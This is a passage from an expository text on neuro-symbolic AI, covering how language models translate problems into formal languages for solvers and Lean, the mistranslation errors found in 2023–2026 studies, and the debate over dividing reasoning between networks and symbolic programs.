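Suppose the model mistranslates the first clue as blue < yellow. Pan and colleagues found a similar error, in which GPT-4 confused "above" and "below". Blue is still in position 4, so yellow must be in position 5, and the solver returns yellow as the book on the far right. This answer is wrong even though the deduction is valid. The only sign of the error is that white and green could now swap places, which a program that stops at the first solution would miss.

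When a translation broke the grammar of the formal language, Logic-LM gave the solver's error message to the model, which tried again. On FOLIO, a set of logic problems written by experts, this raised the share of GPT-4's translations that would run from 79.9 to 85.8 percent. The accuracy of those that ran stayed at about 80 percent, because the solver returns no error when a translation is grammatical but reverses the meaning of a clue.

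### Does the solver still help?

In 2023 the solver usually helped. This table compares GPT-4 reasoning step by step in words with GPT-4 translating for a solver:

| Problems | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with a solver |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering puzzles, like the one about books | 75% | 88% |
| FOLIO | 71% | 79% |
| Law school admission puzzles | 35% | 43% |
| Chains of simple made-up rules | 99% | 83% |

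Only a third of the translated law school puzzles would run. For the rest, Logic-LM used the model's own step-by-step answer.

The gains in planning were larger. LLM+P used the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which divides a task into two files. A person wrote the domain file, which lists the possible actions, when each is allowed and what it changes. GPT-4 wrote the problem file, which lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. The planner then solved 90 percent of the block-stacking tasks, while GPT-4 on its own found a correct plan for 30 percent. The combination solved none of the floor-painting tasks. Liu and colleagues trace most failures to faulty problem files, such as ones that did not connect neighbouring tiles.

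He and Wang (2025), in *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, used GPT-4o to test which problems benefit from a solver. On hard logic puzzles with many possible arrangements, having the model write code for a solver raised accuracy from 9 to 62 percent. On a test of whether everyday scientific facts support a conclusion, having it translate the facts into a logic language lowered accuracy from 82 to 27 percent. People fill in unstated rules when they read such facts. The model often left those rules out of its translation, and the solver had no other way to get them. The encyclopedias that Cyc's builders first used also left out this kind of knowledge.

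Accuracy also depends on which formal language the model translates into. On one set of puzzles, *Adaptive Selection of Symbolic Languages for Improving LLM Logical Reasoning* (2025) reports 90 percent accuracy with a language for satisfiability solvers and 42 percent with first-order logic, the standard logic of objects and relations. On another set, first-order logic was better by 27 points.

Newer models have weakened the case for a separate solver. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested models without tools on 360 new planning tasks, and repeated the test with every meaningful name, such as "truck" or "drive", replaced by a random string.

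| System | Solved with normal names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a prize-winning planner | 234 | 234 |

The random names make no difference to a planner, which uses only the form of the rules. Gemini lost some accuracy but still nearly matched the best planner, so it cannot have relied mainly on familiar words. But it recognised four of the eight kinds of task from their structure, and may have seen similar ones in training.

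This tested only reasoning, since the tasks were already in PDDL. Planners also kept some advantages. Scorpion Maidu solved 31 of the 45 planetary rover tasks, compared with 16 for Gemini. The planners ran on a single processor core, often for only seconds, while the language models needed large clusters of chips and far more energy.

A smaller comparison favours the language model more strongly. In *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved all 48 problems in each of two kinds of task, while the planner Fast Downward solved 13 and 7 within five minutes. But the experimenters chose problems that would be hard for the planners.

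### A valid proof of the wrong statement

A solver's guarantee covers only the symbols it receives. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* that renaming Cube to P₁ in a translated formula leaves its logic unchanged, which is the same point Drew McDermott made about suggestive names.

Brunello and colleagues therefore want a translation to include a list of its symbols, the intended meaning of each in plain language, and any background rules. They also treat choosing the symbols and translating a sentence into them as separate tasks. For example, "Every student passed some exam" can become a statement that every student has the property PassedSomeExam. This is correct, but the reasoner cannot infer from it which exam a student passed. A language model can now choose the symbols, which Brooks considered the hard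 part, but the survey found no work that directly measures how well it does so.

Translation errors are easier to measure in mathematics. Lean is a formal language with a checker that accepts a statement only if it is well formed, and a proof only if every step follows. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had models translate, but not prove, 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean, and looked for translations that Lean accepted but that changed the original meaning.

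| Translator | Accepted by Lean as well formed | Wrong meaning found among these |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 24% | 7 of 54 |
| GPT-5.2 with search and Lean's error messages | 87% | 54 of 198 |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94% | 1 of 214 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96% | 3 of 218 |

When GPT-5.2 used tools, at least 27 percent of its well-formed translations were therefore wrong. Access to Lean's error messages made many more translations well formed, but nearly half of the additional ones failed the test of meaning. As with Logic-LM, the feedback corrected a statement's form without ensuring that its meaning was right.

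The last two rows show a large improvement, but their error counts are minimums, because the reviewers looked for errors only among translations that GPT-5.2, acting as judge, had rejected. These reviewers were language models, including Opus 5.5 itself, whereas people checked the second row. The newer models may also have seen the textbooks in training.

Even a 1% error rate matters when a problem contains many statements, because small errors add up as they do in a perceptual front end.

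Some mistranslations are very hard to spot. One textbook statement says that a set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. To avoid undefined expressions, Lean's mathematical library assigns zero as the inverse of any matrix that has none, including the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix then meets both conditions without containing the identity. The Lean translation is therefore false, but it reads almost word for word like the original, and one of three human reviewers gave it ten out of ten.

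A translator can also turn a false statement into a true one. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) put errors into steps of mathematical reasoning and had eight systems translate them into Lean. In one case, a false claim depended on an x for which 3ˣ = 5. The specialised translator Kimina declared x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies the equation, so the translated claim had no counterexamples, which made it true and provable in Lean.

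Cornish and colleagues call this "silent correction". All four specialised translators did it often, and those best at translating correct steps did it most. General-purpose models such as Claude Opus 4.7 did it much less. Silent correction defeats the purpose of a checker, because an engineer who uses Lean to find mistakes in a model's reasoning would receive a proof even when the reasoning was wrong.

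People make translation errors too. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, examined the formulas researchers use as correct answers when testing translators. In the part of FOLIO they checked, 42.5 percent of the entries contained a wrong formula, although experts had written them. Correcting the answers raised the measured accuracy of three models by 11 to 23 points, so earlier tests had marked some good translations as wrong.

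### When the model writes the rules

In LLM+P, a person still wrote the rules about what each action does. A model that also writes these rules could remove much of the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) tested this with DeepSeek v4 Flash, an open-weight language model. The model received the task in ordinary English and the names of the possible actions. It then wrote both PDDL files, ran a planner on them, and revised them if something looked wrong.

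A simulator checked whether the final plans worked on 106 problems. PDDLCoder solved 89.6 percent of them. The same model solved 74.5 percent when it planned step by step in words, without a planner, and two older translation systems solved 45.3 and 34.9 percent. A planner can still help, but only if the translation is good enough. With Llama 4 Scout, a weaker model, PDDLCoder solved none of the problems, mostly because the files were not valid PDDL.

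Much of PDDLCoder's success came from checking its plans. In one task, a robot arm moves coloured rings between pegs. The English description does not state that the arm cannot take a ring from underneath another, and the model often left this rule out. The planner then produced a plan that was valid under the incomplete rules but physically impossible. PDDLCoder therefore called the language model again to compare each plan with the description. It solved 93 percent of the ring problems with this check and 40 percent without it.

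This is McCarthy's qualification problem again. The language model had the common sense that the rules lacked, but applied it only when another step prompted it to look for mistakes. On the ring problems, the model scored slightly higher, at 97 percent, when it planned in words, perhaps because it did not have to write down every condition first. Laule and colleagues ran each test only once, so small differences like this one may be due to chance.

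Standard tests may also make translation look easier than it is. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers*, point out that each part of a typical test description corresponds directly to a piece of PDDL. They wrote short, natural descriptions that expand into very large formal problems, and found that language models sometimes failed to translate them. The models did better when they wrote a program to generate the PDDL.

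Specialists spent years writing XCON's 6,200 rules. A language model can draft such rules quickly, but someone still has to find the wrong ones, and a plausible draft may be harder to check than an obviously bad one. Models can also reduce the amount of checking. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, a model marked translations as doubtful, and people then reviewed those. Checking about a fifth of the FOLIO entries was enough to bring the set to 90 percent accuracy. Without the model's marks, reviewers would have had to check more than three quarters.

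### When the model finds the proof

Recent work in mathematics reverses the division of labour. The language model looks for a proof, and Lean checks it.

In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. Roughly, the theorem limits how much a quantum computer can reduce the number of times it has to read its input, compared with an ordinary computer. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, 2026) reports that a research system running an Anthropic model found the proof on the third day of a run. *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026), by Scott Aaronson, who co-proposed the conjecture, says that the proof has a Lean certificate and that human experts have read and understood it.

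GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture on 4 December 2026. The conjecture held that any smooth space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. According to the article, six papers construct "exotic" spheres that are counterexamples, and the proof checker Lean has verified the main result.

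| | Translating for a solver | Finding proofs for Lean |
|---|---|---|
| The language model | states the problem formally | finds the argument |
| The symbolic program | finds the answer | checks every step |
| People still need to check | the whole translation | that the formal theorem and its definitions have the intended meaning |

The new arrangement makes mistranslation easier to manage. A long proof may contain thousands of formal steps, but Lean rejects any that do not follow. Experts can therefore concentrate on checking the theorem statement and the definitions it uses, which are usually much shorter than the proof.

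These results are hard to describe as a network perceiving and symbols reasoning. A trained network chose which constructions to try and which intermediate results to prove, and that is reasoning by any ordinary standard. A defender of GOFAI could correctly answer that a proof is still a structure of symbols that obeys explicit rules, but those rules only determine which steps are allowed. GOFAI also relied on explicit procedures to choose good steps, and here a trained network chose them.

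Mathematics is an especially favourable case because its problems can be stated exactly and a program can check the answers. Platzer (2024), in *Intersymbolic AI*, gives the example of inferring that it is not raining because rain would make the road wet and the road is dry. Logic guarantees this inference, but a system still has to establish from a camera image that the road is dry, and Platzer would leave that to a neural network. Lean can't check such an observation, so the proofs of 2026 are not evidence of how well a perceptual front end works.

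Learned control can have a similar structure to these proofs. Platzer describes systems in which symbolic methods first describe how a machine behaves, a network learns to control it, and symbolic methods then rule out any dangerous actions the network chooses.

### Lappin's case for keeping the parts separate

In *Neuro-symbolic Models in AI* (2025), the computational linguist Shalom Lappin compared two ways of building hybrids. "Injective" models put symbolic information inside a network or its training data. "Federative" models keep the network and the symbolic reasoner separate and connect them through an interface, as the front-end plan does.

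Lappin found little benefit from injection. Adding grammatical structure to language models, for example, typically improved their scores by one or two percentage points. The federative examples did better. In one, a network labelled images and a separate program learned rules from the labels. This system learned to recognise valid Sudoku grids with much less training data than networks alone, and it coped better with rotated images. In another, GPT-4o wrote code for an optimisation solver and so did much better on problems such as finding the shortest route through a set of places.

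The evidence is limited, and Lappin calls the advantage of federative models a conjecture. Llama 3.1 did not do well on the route-finding and similar problems even with the solver. The injective examples were mostly networks with added grammar or expert features, and did not include systems like DeepProbLog, which train a network through rules. Lappin also judged that language models lacked stable, deep reasoning abilities. That judgment is much less accurate today, and it was one of the main reasons for wanting a separate reasoner.

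### Who is using whom?

Gary Marcus drew a stronger conclusion from the same period in his July 2025 essay *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*. OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 could write and run code, and they did better on hard problems when they used such tools. A code interpreter manipulates symbols by explicit rules, so Marcus argued that the leading companies had adopted, without admitting it, the hybrid approach he had recommended for years.

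The opposing view is that these systems reverse the old plan and make the symbolic program, in Hinton's terms, the servant. On this view, the language model controls how the problem is defined, whether code is written, what the code does and whether the result is accepted. It uses the interpreter as a mathematician uses a calculator.

A language model can also replace the symbolic tool. *Language Models can be Logical Solvers* (2023) describes LoGiPT, a language model trained on the normally hidden steps of logic solvers to carry out the deductions itself. In the planning results from Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the strongest planner without using any tools. If symbolic tools were the main source of the models' reasoning ability, removing them should have hurt performance far more.

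Marcus is right that symbolic parts improve many of the strongest AI systems. But his argument does not justify a division in which networks only perceive and symbols do the reasoning. Symbolic programs still need much less computation for some searches and can offer guarantees that a network cannot. Even in the planning test where the models had no tools, Corrêa and colleagues used a symbolic program to check every plan the models produced, and counted only the valid ones.
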